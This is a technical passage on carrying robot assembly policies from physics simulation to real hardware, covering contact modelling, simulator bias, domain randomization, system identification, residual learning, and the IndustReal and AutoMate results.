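Calculating the forces is the difficult part. Let $f_n$ be the push perpendicular to the surfaces and $v_n$ the speed at which the parts separate at the end of the step. For each contact the simulator requires

$$f_n \ge 0, \qquad d + v_n \Delta t \ge 0, \qquad f_n\,(d + v_n \Delta t) = 0 .$$

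Surfaces can push but not pull. They may not overlap at the end of a simulation step, and they push only if they are touching at that point. The friction force $f_t$ obeys $\lVert f_t \rVert \le \mu f_n$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $f_n$ is the normal force. If a contact is sliding, friction equals this limit and opposes the motion, and if it is sticking, friction is whatever smaller force prevents sliding. A push at one contact changes the motion at others on the same part, so the simulator has to solve all these conditions together.

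Exact solutions are slow and can be numerically unstable, so physics engines relax the contact conditions. *CLASH* (2026) describes two common shortcuts. Simplifying the friction limit makes the equations linear, but friction may then point in slightly the wrong direction. Softening the contact so that it behaves like a spring lets the parts overlap. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) compared the main methods in *Contact Models in Robotics* and found that some common approximations can severely widen the reality gap.

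Contact errors in simulation are large enough to matter in assembly. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the relaxation used in the simulators MuJoCo and Drake makes sliding parts push on each other before they touch, at a distance of $\Delta t \cdot \mu \cdot v$, where $\Delta t$ is the time step, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $v$ is the sliding speed. With a step of 2 milliseconds, a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 50 mm per second, that distance is 0.05 mm. In formulations that soften contact, loaded parts also overlap by an amount proportional to the load.

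Simulators also remove only a share of an existing overlap per step, because removing it all at once would throw the parts apart. If each step removes half, an overlap of 0.4 mm takes three steps to shrink to 0.05 mm.

### Tight clearances and the Factory simulator

A standard 4 mm peg is 0.104 mm narrower than its hole, which leaves about 0.05 mm on each side. If a simulator lets the surfaces overlap by that much, the peg enters a hole that is too small, and if it keeps them that far apart, the peg jams in a hole that fits. *Factory* (Narang, Storey and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier simulation studies of insertion typically used clearances of 0.5 to 10 mm.

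Accurate shapes also take a lot of computation. Simulators work fastest with convex shapes, which have no hollows, but sockets and screw threads do have hollows. Software can approximate such a part with many convex pieces, which distorts its surfaces, or use a mesh of triangles. A good mesh of a nut and bolt has 10,000 to 50,000 triangles, and the number of triangle pairs to check grows with the square of the number of triangles. Narang and colleagues calculated that simulating one small nut and bolt with 16,000 contacts would require the solver to move about 77 gigabytes of data per second, which limited a leading graphics processor to about 20 nut-and-bolt pairs. The previous standard for general-purpose simulators was one nut-and-bolt pair at a twentieth of real speed.

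Narang and colleagues at NVIDIA replaced the convex pieces with a signed distance field, a three-dimensional grid that stores the distance from each point to the part's surface, with a negative sign inside the part. The grid usually has at least 256 cells along each side. To check a point on the bolt against the nut, the program looks up one value, and the direction in which the values rise fastest gives the direction of the push. On a part 25 mm across, the cells are about 0.1 mm wide, roughly the size of the clearance, though interpolating between them recovers some finer detail.

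The researchers then reduced the number of contacts. Many small forces on a rigid part can be replaced by a few that add up to the same total force and twist, so the program groups neighbouring contacts whose surfaces face the same way and keeps a few from each group. For the small nut and bolt, this cut 16,000 contacts to 300. The researchers could then use a solver that handles contacts one after another and needs far fewer repetitions. This let them simulate 1,024 nut-and-bolt pairs in real time on one graphics processor.

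Inaccurate part models are a separate problem. Narang and colleagues used parts from a standard assembly test board designed by NIST, the US standards institute. The public design files gave nuts, bolts and pegs the wrong clearances, the network plug and its socket overlapped, and the USB socket lacked the features that hold the plug. They drew up 60 corrected models, including loose and tight versions at the limits of the permitted tolerances. A factory that trains in simulation would need equally accurate models of its own parts.

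The Factory paper made training with realistic clearances computationally practical, but it did not test any policy on a real robot. Its comparison with reality was indirect, showing that the simulated forces during nut tightening fell in the middle of the range that people had produced with a wrench. The simulator could not yet represent flexible features such as the clip on a network plug, and large flat surfaces could sink into each other.

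### What newer simulators have added

Factory still computes forces at points. Newton, an open-source engine, can spread them over an area. It gives each body a pressure that rises with depth and places the contact surface where the two bodies' pressures are equal. Adding up the pressure over this surface gives the total force and the resistance to tilting. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), from Holiday Robotics, extends Newton with materials that stiffen as they compress, friction that drops once sliding starts, and motors with electrical limits and heating. In one of its simulations, fingers modelled with pressure patches rolled a slender part without dropping it, but dropped it when the same motion was simulated with point contacts.

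Holiday Robotics compared its contact model with reference calculations, not with measurements on hardware, so the extra physics is more detailed but not shown to be more accurate. In another test, the company gave two solvers the same shapes, starting position and finger commands for lifting a battery. Its own solver lifted the battery in 20 of 20 runs, while MuJoCo's succeeded in 1 of 20 with one setting and none of 20 with another. The choice of solver therefore changed the outcome, but the company had tuned the grasp with its own solver, so the result does not show which was right.

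Other work has made contact simulation faster. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) computes each contact force from a direct formula and runs two to three times as fast in scenes with dense contact. Faster simulation allows more practice, but *Physical AI* (2026) notes that it does not remove errors in the physics.

### Why training magnifies the errors

Training keeps the behaviours that score well in simulation, whether because they are good or because the simulator errs in their favour. Simulator errors therefore do more harm than they would if they affected all behaviours equally. Suppose two policies would each succeed 70 per cent of the time on the real robot, and the simulator independently scores each one ten percentage points too high or too low with equal probability. The higher score is 80 per cent three times out of four, so it averages 75 per cent. With ten equally good policies, the highest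 score averages almost exactly 80 per cent. The highest score is therefore too high on average, even though the errors for each policy average zero.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias. Let $\xi$ stand for uncertain physical parameters such as friction, $J(\pi,\xi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ under those values, and $\hat{J}_n(\pi)$ for its average return over $n$ sampled sets of values. The bias is

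$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\pi} \hat{J}_n(\pi)\right] - \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right] \ge 0 .$$

The bias is the best score that training finds in the sampled simulators, averaged over possible samples, minus the best score that any single policy could achieve over the full range of conditions. It cannot be negative, even if the errors in the parameters are as often too high as too low.

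An insertion task makes the formula concrete. A gripper holds a plug between two rubber-faced fingers, each pressing with 40 newtons, and seating the plug takes a push of 40 newtons. Friction on the two faces can carry at most $2 \times \mu \times 40$ newtons. With $\mu = 0.8$ that is 64 newtons, and the plug goes in. With $\mu = 0.4$ it is 32 newtons, and the plug slides back through the fingers. The robot could instead spend two more seconds shifting its grip until a ledge on the fingers sits behind the plug, after which friction no longer matters. With the discount factor of 0.99 and twenty decisions a second, as before, the returns are:

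| Policy | Return at $\mu = 0.8$ | Return at $\mu = 0.4$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinch and push, 2 seconds | 0.68 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Shift grip, then push, 4 seconds | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If the simulator uses a coefficient of 0.8, training selects pinch and push. On a real station with a coefficient of 0.4, the return of that policy drops from 0.68 to zero. The same error would not have reduced the slower policy's return.

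Suppose the fingers are dry half the time and oily the other half, and the engineer measures friction once and builds the simulator around that value. The best simulated return is 0.68 after a dry measurement and 0.45 after an oily one, or 0.56 on average. No policy can average more than 0.45 across both conditions, so the bias is 0.11. The installed policies average only 0.40, because half of them are the pinch. Training on both values, as in domain randomization, would have selected the slower policy.

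The proof assumes that the real station is one of the cases the simulator could represent, so it does not cover a contact model of the wrong form. The proof also concerns averages, so the real peg-insertion result could exceed the simulated one.

*Real-IKEA* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated drawers. Policies trained on coarse shapes, with the holes in the handles filled in, learned to pinch and pull, while those trained on accurate shapes learned to hook a finger through the handle. A scripted pinch-and-pull opened every drawer with a knob when the drawer ran smoothly, but none when resistance was high. Filling in the holes kept the policies from learning the sturdier method. The evidence is limited because all the tests were in simulation and the paper shows the learned behaviours in images without reporting their success rates.

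### Would a good enough simulator remove the problem?

These failures would disappear with better simulators only if those simulators could reproduce contact accurately at training speed. Factory and its successors have made this much more plausible for rigid parts. Clips, seals and cables bend, however, and *TDC* (2026) notes that fitting a simulator's parameters to real data helps only as far as its contact model can represent the real contact. Aljalbout and colleagues consider an exact copy of the real dynamics unachievable in practice.

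Engineers would also need accurate parameter values for each station and would have to keep them up to date. The errors in the public part files and the polished gripper pads are problems of measurement and maintenance, which a better physics engine would not solve. The car maker interviewed by Sanneman and colleagues expected a robot to last at least seven years, and friction will change many times in that period.

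A policy can perform much worse on the real robot even when the simulator is nearly exact. In the plug example, pinch and push works only if the friction coefficient is at least 0.5. If the simulator has 0.51 and the real pads 0.49, the policy fails completely. Better simulators make such mismatches rarer, but training makes them more likely. A gentler grip or a faster approach that just succeeds in simulation can receive as much reward as one with a safety margin, or more.

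A simulation does not have to be accurate everywhere for policies trained in it to transfer. *ConCent* (2026) used one real demonstration to match only the contacts that mattered for a pick-and-insert task, and its policies transferred more reliably than ones trained without that constraint. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) recounts a stronger claim that Nick Jakobi made in 1997, that controllers which work reliably in a noisy simulation will transfer however inaccurate it is. This is too strong, because no amount of noise in the friction value would have taught Xu and colleagues' policies to use a hole that the simulator had filled in.

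Under the workable definition in *Physical AI*, a simulator is "good enough" if the errors that matter for the task stay within what the policy tolerates. The claim is then true but much less useful, because the tolerance depends on the policy, and engineers have to run the policy on real parts to find out whether the simulator qualifies.

A simulator that fails this test may still help engineers choose between designs. To check whether it can, Aljalbout and colleagues recommend scoring several policies both in simulation and on the real robot, then correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation near 1 means improvements in simulation usually carry over to the real robot, even if the absolute scores differ. A correlation near zero means engineers have to test each change on the robot, which removes much of the reason for simulating.

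## Methods for carrying a policy from simulation to a real robot

Some transfer methods make the simulator more like the robot, while others train the policy to cope with differences between simulator and robot. Working systems usually combine both approaches, and many add a short period of learning on the physical robot.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

System identification means estimating a simulator's physical parameters from recordings of the real machine. Engineers who use it assume that the simulator's equations are right and only the parameter values are wrong. They record the robot as it moves, replay the same commands in the simulator, and search for the parameters that bring the simulated path closest to the recorded one.

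Bargellini, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Sim2Real Transfer for Torque-Controlled Robots through Real2Sim Dynamics Estimation*, estimated the friction and inertia of a Franka Panda, a seven-jointed research arm, for use in simulation. They first measured each joint's static friction by raising the torque until the joint moved. Joint 5 needed 0.44 newton-metres in one direction and 0.67 in the other. They corrected for gravity by hand, then fitted the remaining friction and inertia values with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm simulates the recorded motion with many candidate sets of parameters, keeps the closest matches, alters them at random and repeats.

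The fit raised the parameter that sets the friction level in joint 1 from 0.55 to 3.40 and lowered the same link's inertia about two of its axes by 27 per cent. The fitted values may not be the true physical ones, because errors in different parameters can cancel. Suppose a joint needs 2 newton-metres to accelerate at 2 radians per second squared. An inertia of 0.7 with a friction torque of 0.6 fits this measurement, as does an inertia of 0.5 with a friction torque of 1.0. At three times the acceleration, the first pair gives 4.8 newton-metres and the second 4.0. The recordings therefore have to cover the speeds and accelerations that the policy will use.

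The method takes little robot time, though engineers must repeat it when the hardware changes. Bargellini and colleagues report smooth transfer, but their arm only reached for points in the air, without making contact. If the simulator's equations are wrong, for example because they treat a flexible part as rigid, Aljalbout and colleagues suggest training a network on the differences between simulated and recorded motion and using it to correct the simulator's output.

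*ConCent* fits the contact surfaces instead. It represents each object as a cluster of small spheres and replays one recorded demonstration in simulation. An evolutionary search then shifts the spheres near the points of contact until the simulated object moves more like the real one. The reward for reinforcement learning follows the order in which surfaces touched during the replay. The task was to put a 40 mm block into a 42 mm square hole. With both the fitted surfaces and this reward, the policy succeeded in 16 of 20 real insertions. It succeeded in 4 without the fitted surfaces and in 6 with neither.

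Fitting reduced the average distance between the replayed block and its recorded position from 13.1 mm to 9.1 mm. That was still several times the 2 mm of play in the hole, so the simulator was far from accurate. Unlike a replay, the policy could correct its path from what it observed.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization does without a single best set of parameters. At the start of each simulated episode the program draws the uncertain parameters $\xi$, such as friction, mass, delay or lighting, from a chosen distribution $p(\xi)$. Training then looks for the policy with the best average return over all of them:

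$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\, J(\pi,\xi) \,\right].$$

Domain randomization assumes that the real robot lies inside the range of simulated ones, or close enough that the policy treats it as one more variation. It needs no real data, but it takes more computing, and engineers have to choose the ranges, which they often centre on identified values. Bargellini and colleagues varied friction by ±10 per cent and inertia by ±5 per cent around their fitted values. Wider ranges made training unstable, and narrower ones made the policy generalize less well.

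The chosen ranges also determine how cautious the policy becomes. In the earlier example of the plug and the oily fingers, the quick pinch has a better average return than the slower shifted grip only if the fingers are dry in more than about two thirds of episodes. If an engineer simulates dry and oily fingers equally often but the real fingers are always dry, the policy learns the shifted grip and the station needlessly loses two seconds on every plug.

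A policy with memory can avoid part of this loss. It could press lightly, detect whether the plug slips, and then choose a method. With dry and oily fingers equally common, its average return would approach 0.56, minus any return lost to the test, compared with 0.45 for the slow policy. Randomization then trains the policy to identify the conditions it is in, so it no longer needs one behaviour that suits them all.

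### From random textures to the Rubik's cube

Training in deliberately noisy simulators goes back to the 1990s. The term domain randomization became established after Tobin and colleagues used it in 2017 for training neural networks on simulated images with randomly varied appearance. Peng and colleagues soon extended the idea to the physics of robot control. In both forms, people had to set the ranges of variation, and tuning them could take months.

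The AI company OpenAI automated that step in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). In automatic domain randomization each parameter $\lambda_i$ has its own range, from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$, and the program adjusts the ends of the range during training:

1. It starts from a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand, so every range has zero width.
2. It picks one parameter at random, sets it to the lower or upper end of its range, and draws the others from within theirs.
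3. It runs the policy in that environment and records the number of successes.
4. When enough results for that end of the range have accumulated, it widens the range if their average is above an upper threshold and narrows it if the average is below a lower one.

The simulation gets harder only as the policy improves. This helps because, in OpenAI's comparison, training from scratch on a fixed range took longer the wider the range was.

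The researchers first tested the method on a simpler task, turning a block in the hand through up to 50 target orientations in a row. A policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 over ten trials on the real hand. A policy trained for the same time with automatically set ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand, a fivefold difference that the simulated scores did not predict. After much longer training on more computers, the automatic version reached 32.0 on the real hand.

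OpenAI trained its Rubik's cube policies over several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, accumulating about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The robot received the sequence of moves and had to learn only how to handle the cube. Each policy had ten trials of 43 moves in a row, which is as hard as solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. The best policy finished the whole sequence in two trials and at least half of it in six. Those results depended on sensors built into the cube that measured the angle of each face. With cameras alone, the same policy got halfway in two trials and never finished. The policy with hand-set ranges never got halfway.

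Randomization mattered even more for the network that located the cube in camera images. When trained on simulated images without randomization, it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real photographs. When trained on randomized images, its errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real photographs.

The policy had a memory and adapted as it ran. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds, and it eventually settled at 4 seconds per flip. Erasing the memory partway through slowed it down again.

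Another OpenAI result is less encouraging for factories. The researchers reran a policy from their previous project, unchanged, and its average on the block task fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. They attributed the drop to changes in the physical setup and the simulation since then, which had not been made with the policy in mind.

According to *SPARR* (Guo, Akinola and colleagues, 2026), policies trained with randomization can become too conservative and can still fail when reality differs in a way that nobody simulated.

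### Fitting the ranges to real data

A compromise is to fit the distribution of simulator parameters to real data. In 2018, Chebotar and colleagues proposed doing this during training. With this type of method, engineers train a policy on an initial range of parameters, run it a few times on the robot, shift the range towards parameters that reproduce the recorded motion, and train again. Tiboni and colleagues estimate the ranges from an existing set of recordings, which avoids repeated runs on the robot.

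These methods can reduce over-caution by dropping conditions that never occur at the real station. They are also limited by what the recordings cover. A log of the arm moving freely contains no information about friction between plug and socket, so it can't justify narrowing the friction range. If all the recordings come from one morning, the range may also exclude the higher gearbox temperatures of the afternoon.

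### Teachers with information the robot will not have

Teacher-student training uses the exact part positions that only a simulator can supply. Engineers first train a teacher policy on these positions by reinforcement learning, which is comparatively quick. They then train a student policy to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from the sensor readings the real robot will have.

*TRANSIC* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this scheme for four steps in assembling a small table. Each teacher ran until it had produced 10,000 successful attempts. The students learned from joint positions and simulated point clouds (sets of three-dimensional points, like those from a depth camera). The researchers also recorded 59 matched pairs of real and simulated point clouds and penalized the network for encoding the two members of a pair differently. Without these pairs, the finished system's average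 success on the real robot fell from 81 to 55 per cent.

Teacher-student training fails when the teacher's behaviour depends on information the student lacks. A teacher that is given the socket's position to a hundredth of a millimetre inserts the part without searching, so a student that can locate the socket only roughly has no example of what to do when it misses. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to combine imitation of the teacher with further reinforcement learning, so that the student can learn its own way of searching.

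A related technique, the asymmetric actor-critic, needs no second training stage. The critic receives the exact state of the simulation, while the actor receives only realistic sensor readings. The robot needs only the actor once training ends. OpenAI trained its cube policy this way.

### Choosing actions that a controller can absorb

How much simulation errors affect a policy on a real robot depends partly on whether the policy outputs joint torques or target positions. Bargellini and colleagues let the policy set joint torques directly, so any error in simulated friction or inertia became an error in motion, and they had to identify these parameters carefully. If the policy outputs target positions instead, a controller on the real arm compares target and actual positions many times a second and corrects much of the difference.

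Under impedance control with stiffness $K$, an unmodelled friction force $f$ can leave the tool up to $f/K$ short of its target. With 2 newtons of friction and a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the tool can stop 4 mm short. Raising the stiffness tenfold cuts this to 0.4 mm, but the arm then presses ten times as hard if the target lies inside the socket wall. Engineers can therefore use high stiffness to approach the socket and low stiffness to insert the part, provided that the simulator switches stiffness in the same way.

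Jiang and colleagues found that the most convenient actions for learning transferred poorly to the real robot. Their teachers set the position of the hand through a controller that relies on accurate values for the robot's mass, inertia and joint friction. Commands to the individual joints behaved consistently in simulation and on the real arm, but learning with them by trial and error was impractical. They therefore trained the teachers with hand movements, recorded the resulting joint positions, and trained the student to output those.

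Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, found explicit system identification largely unnecessary once the real controller compensated for gravity and both the simulated and the real arm reached most target positions accurately. Their robot picked up household objects, a task in which an error of a few millimetres rarely matters, but the same error would matter when inserting a plug with 0.1 mm of clearance.

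### Residual policies

A residual policy adds a learned correction to the output of an existing controller:

$$a_t = a_t^{\text{base}} + a_t^{\text{res}} .$$

In residual learning, a policy learns corrections to the output of a base controller, which can be a conventional program or a policy trained in simulation. This relies on the base being roughly right, so that small corrections are enough and early practice on the robot stays close to sensible behaviour.

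Policies transferred without practice on the real robot often fall short of what a factory needs, which is the argument for adding that practice. *Isaac Lab* (2025) cites success rates of 83 to 99 per cent for IndustReal, a project on gears, pegs and similar parts. Guo and colleagues put success rates on harder benchmarks at up to 80 per cent, and they take the usual requirement in industry to be 95 per cent or more.

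The SPARR system trains a base policy in simulation for about a day. This policy receives the positions of the arm and its goal, but no camera images. On the real robot, the goal position it receives is up to 1 mm off in each horizontal direction, to imitate the error of a camera-based estimate. The researchers run the base policy with small random changes to its actions until they have 20 successful attempts, and record the changes as examples of corrections. An off-policy algorithm then spends half an hour training a residual policy, which corrects the base policy's actions. The residual policy receives two camera images, the contact forces and the base policy's proposed action, and it earns a reward only when the plug is in place. The program adds any attempt that succeeds faster than the median of the stored examples to those examples, which pushes the policy towards shorter cycles.

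SPARR succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of attempts on each of ten insertion tasks, with 20 attempts per task. Its success rate was 38.4 per cent higher in relative terms than that of the base policies alone, and its cycle time was 29.7 per cent shorter. A policy trained from the same 20 examples for the same half hour, but without a base policy, performed poorly.

Guo and colleagues chose the ten tasks from a set of 100 because their base policies succeeded in over 99 per cent of simulated attempts, so the results apply to tasks where simulation training has already gone well. No one demonstrated the task or intervened during training, but the researchers had guided the arm by hand to find each socket's true position, which is used to calculate the reward. A policy with a true success rate of 95 per cent would also succeed in 20 out of 20 attempts in more than a third of such tests.

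### Learning from human corrections

A residual can also learn from human corrections. In TRANSIC, an operator watches the simulation-trained policy control the real arm and takes over with a six-axis mouse when the policy is about to fail. The system records the robot's position before and after each correction and trains a residual to predict the difference. A second output, the gate, learns when a correction is needed and switches the residual on or off once the robot works alone.

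Jiang and colleagues collected between 17 and 100 corrected attempts per task. They compared their method with (1) running the simulation-trained policy directly, (2) using randomization and altered training data, and (3) retraining the policy on the corrections by behavioural cloning. Each percentage in the table comes from 20 attempts.

| Task | Direct transfer | Randomization and data augmentation | Retrained on corrections | TRANSIC |
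|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the tabletop against a corner | 10% | 35% | 55% | 100% |
| Reach and grasp a table leg | 35% | 60% | 35% | 95% |
| Insert the leg in its hole | 0% | 15% | 15% | 45% |
| Screw the leg in | 0% | 35% | 50% | 85% |

Retraining the policy did worse than TRANSIC on every task, although it also used human corrections. In the experiments, new data tended to overwrite what the retrained policies had learned in simulation, whereas TRANSIC trains a separate residual and leaves the original policy intact. TRANSIC also coped with errors without being given a description of them. When the camera data, controller, gripper, surface friction or object's shape was deliberately worsened, it still averaged 77 per cent success, compared with 18 per cent for the best rival method.

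TRANSIC did poorly on insertion, the task closest to factory assembly. Insertion took 489 human corrections, more than any other task, and the policy still failed in 11 of 20 attempts. Corrections can show the arm where to go, but a person using a mouse cannot feel the contact, and the policy had no force reading either. Collecting corrections is also laborious, since an operator must watch every attempt.

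### Training on simulated and real data together

Instead of training in simulation first and correcting later, engineers can mix the two kinds of data in one training run. For imitation learning the objective is a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}},$$

in which simulated data supplies variety and real data anchors the policy to the true images and dynamics. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work by Maddukuri and colleagues that showed the benefit for camera-based manipulation, and report similar gains for large pretrained robot models. The weight $\alpha$ matters because simulated attempts are so much cheaper that they would otherwise swamp the real ones. Niu and colleagues adjust the balance case by case: their reinforcement-learning method penalizes simulated steps that differ strongly from the real dynamics.

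### Simulations built from real scenes

Building a simulation by hand takes time, so researchers increasingly reconstruct it from photographs or video. Software can recover the shapes in a scene from several views, and newer models can estimate an object's whole shape from one picture. Neural rendering then produces realistic images from new camera angles. Torne and colleagues trained a first policy on real demonstrations, used it to help train a teacher policy in a reconstructed scene, and then trained a student policy on both simulated attempts and the original demonstrations.

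A simulated scene that looks right may still behave wrongly. Aljalbout and colleagues note a considerable gap in inferring how parts move relative to each other, such as a door on its hinge, and *ConCent* criticizes scene reconstructions for ignoring which contacts determine whether the task succeeds. Its own pipeline fits the contact surfaces, trains a policy in simulation, renders the simulated attempts as realistic images, and trains a vision-language-action model on them. That model produced the 16 successes in 20. The pipeline's only real-world information about the task's physics was one demonstration.

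### Generated worlds for vision-language-action models

Choi and colleagues generated 100 entire scenes for training in simulation. The language model GPT-4o turns an instruction such as "put the pen in the pen holder" into a layout of objects, and a generative model creates their three-dimensional shapes and the background. GPT-4o then checks the result and rejects physically implausible scenes. The researchers took a vision-language-action model trained by imitation on real robot data and trained it further in the generated scenes with reinforcement learning, for five days on eight graphics processors. The model was rewarded only for success.

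After the extra training, the model's success rate in simulation rose from 9.7 to 79.8 per cent. On a real arm with a single webcam, it rose from 21.7 to 75 per cent across 12 scenes, with 120 attempts before the training and 120 after. Execution failures, such as missed grasps, fell from 67 to 18 per cent of attempts. One scene involved a screwdriver, which was not in the generated training set. The original model never succeeded with it, while the retrained model succeeded in five of ten attempts.

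Variety in the training scenes helped more than careful construction. A model trained on three hand-built scenes succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts in those scenes but only 36 per cent in the generated ones. Models trained on one generated scene succeeded in 53 per cent of attempts in scenes they had not seen, and those trained on 50 succeeded in 78 per cent. The gains levelled off between 25 and 50 scenes, but the total amount of computing was fixed, so models practised less in each scene as the number of scenes grew.

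The experiments covered only picking up an object and placing it on another, mainly because the generator could not reliably produce much else. Placing a cup on a saucer tolerates errors that would jam a connector. A factory needs the exact dimensions of its own parts, which the generator does not supply, and usually has little need for invented scenes. Generated scenes seem more useful for the early steps of assembly, such as finding and picking up parts under changing light.

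### Matching a method to a failure

Suppose an insertion policy seats a plug in 98 of 100 simulated attempts but only 8 of 20 real ones. It takes the socket's position from a camera and sends target positions to an impedance controller. Of the 12 failures, five end with the plug beside the socket, four with the plug jammed at the rim, and three with the plug sliding back between the fingers. A few checks separate the causes:

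| Observation | Likely cause | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Joint sensors show that the tool stopped short of its target | Joint friction, gravity or an unrecorded change of gripper | System identification, gravity compensation, or higher stiffness before contact |
| The tool reached its target, but the socket was elsewhere | Camera error | Randomize the socket estimate by the measured error, so that the policy learns to search |
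| The plug jams although it is well aligned | Wrong part dimensions or simulated contact | Correct the part model, fit the contact surfaces to a demonstration, or train a residual on the robot |
| The plug slips when the fingers are worn or oily | Friction outside the simulated range | Randomize friction over measured values for new, worn and oily fingers |
| The plug hits the surface harder than in simulation | Delay | Measure the delay and include it in training |

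The joint check should come first because it takes minutes and a tracking error can produce the same symptoms as the other causes. For example, a tool that stops short also hits the rim. If the socket estimate is wrong and the policy was trained to imitate a teacher, widening the randomization may not be enough, because the student's training may never have included a search for the socket. The student then needs to be trained with reinforcement learning as well.

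Training on the real robot is best left for the failures that remain. A method like SPARR first collects 20 successful attempts, which takes about 50 tries at the present success rate and about 25 once the base policy succeeds in 16 of 20. Human corrections are an alternative if nobody can write an automatic test for success. Neither approach is likely to fix a policy that has learned the wrong strategy in simulation. For example, if the policy relies on a pinch that the real fingers cannot hold, a small correction to its path will not stop the slipping, and the engineers have to change the simulator and train again.

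## Simulation-trained assembly policies tested on real parts

Assembly is a hard test of these transfer methods because it depends on contact, which simulators model poorly, and because its tolerances are often smaller than the position errors of most cameras. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that several earlier attempts to transfer assembly policies had used large parts or clearances of a millimetre or more. Most had also relied on human demonstrations, a pre-planned motion or further training on the real robot. Their own system used none of these aids.

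### IndustReal

IndustReal used a Franka Panda research arm with a wrist camera to handle round and rectangular pegs 8 to 16 mm across, gears 20 to 60 mm across and US household plugs. The pegs and gears had clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. Tang and colleagues trained the policies with PPO in the Factory simulator. The insertion policy received positions but no images or forces, and it sent small shifts of the tool's target to an impedance controller. With ordinary training, it succeeded in about 12 per cent of simulated attempts. The researchers then changed how they weighted experience, scored progress and chose where attempts began, and added a correction for the real arm.

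The weighting stops a policy from profiting when the simulator lets parts overlap. After each simulated episode, a program sampled 1,000 points on and inside the plug and recorded the greatest depth $d$ to which any of them had entered the socket. It discarded the episode if $d$ exceeded 1 mm. Otherwise it multiplied the return $G$ by a weight that shrinks as the overlap grows:

$$G' = \left(1 - \tanh\frac{d}{\epsilon_d}\right) G .$$

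The constant $\epsilon_d$ sets how fast the weight falls as overlap increases. If it were 1 mm, an episode with 0.5 mm of overlap would keep 54 per cent of its return. Policies trained this way succeeded in 85 to 88 per cent of simulated attempts. Success stayed below 40 per cent without the correction, or with only the discarding or only the weighting, even when the researchers counted insertions that exploited the overlap.

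IndustReal introduced a reward that uses a signed distance field of the plug in its seated position to measure how far 1,000 points on the moving plug are from the seated surface. The distances are all zero when the plug is seated, and spinning a round peg leaves them at zero. Engineers usually reward a policy for bringing a few marker points on the plug close to matching points at the goal. Markers along the plug's axis cannot distinguish a correctly turned rectangular peg from one turned the wrong way, and markers off the axis penalize a round peg for rotations that make no difference. Success in simulation was 88.6 per cent with the distance-field reward, 54.2 per cent with markers on three axes and 15.4 per cent with markers on one.

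Success also depended on the peg's starting heights during training. A standard curriculum starts with the peg partly inserted and gradually raises its starting height, but policies trained this way often failed when the peg started above the hole, and their success rate was 32.4 per cent. Tang and colleagues sampled the whole range of heights from the beginning and removed the easiest starts as the policy improved, which produced the 88.6 per cent success rate.

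The correction on the real arm, the action integrator, reduces steady-state error, the distance that remains between tool and target when the arm stops moving. A policy's action $a_t$ is a small shift. Normally the controller adds it to the tool's current position $x_t$ to get the next target, whereas the integrator adds it to the previous target $x^d_t$:

$$x^d_{t+1} = x_t + a_t \quad\text{(usual)}, \qquad x^d_{t+1} = x^d_t + a_t \quad\text{(integrator)}.$$

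In the earlier example of an arm with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and 2 newtons of friction, a target 1 mm ahead pulls the tool with only 0.5 newtons, so the arm does not move. The usual rule then sets the target 1 mm ahead of the tool again, and the arm stays where it is. The integrator instead moves the target a further 1 mm ahead at every step, so the pull equals the friction after four steps and the arm moves on the fifth. This is risky when the plug presses against a surface, because the target keeps advancing and the force keeps growing, so a variant limits how far the correction can accumulate. In 60 reaching trials on the real arm, the integrator left an error of about 2 mm, compared with 4.45 mm for the manufacturer's controller.

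For the insertion test, the researchers placed each part loosely in the gripper and guided the arm by hand to the seated position to record the target. They then gave the policy that target with an added error of up to 2 mm in each horizontal direction. It succeeded in 46 of 60 attempts with pegs, 37 of 40 with gears and 17 of 20 with household plugs, which had not appeared in training, for a total of 100 of 120. In another test, the robot found the parts with its camera, picked them up and inserted them, succeeding in 107 of 120 attempts. Tang and colleagues suspect that the artificial error in the insertion test was harsher than the errors the camera and the earlier steps produced.

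### AutoMate

IndustReal's training method did not extend well to other shapes. In *AutoMate*, Tang, Akinola and colleagues (2024) applied it to 100 different two-part assemblies in simulation, where its success rate averaged 38 per cent. Because pulling a plug out is much easier than putting it in, *AutoMate* creates examples of insertion from recordings of removal. A simulated robot removes each plug 100 times and carries it to random positions, and the program reverses the recorded paths. It reverses only the positions, since the speeds and accelerations would be physically impossible in reverse.

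During training, the policy earns an extra reward for staying close to one of the reversed paths. The policy's path and the reversed path run at different speeds, so the program matches them with dynamic time warping, an algorithm that pairs points on two sequences in order and can match one point to several. This raised the average over the 100 assemblies to 81.5 per cent. Small-diameter plugs, and sockets with internal steps or little contact surface, remained the hardest.

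Tang and colleagues also trained one policy for 20 assemblies, giving it a compact description of each part's shape. Training it to imitate the 20 separate policies produced only 29 per cent success in simulation. Further training with reinforcement learning, using IndustReal's method of sampling starting heights, raised this to 80 per cent.

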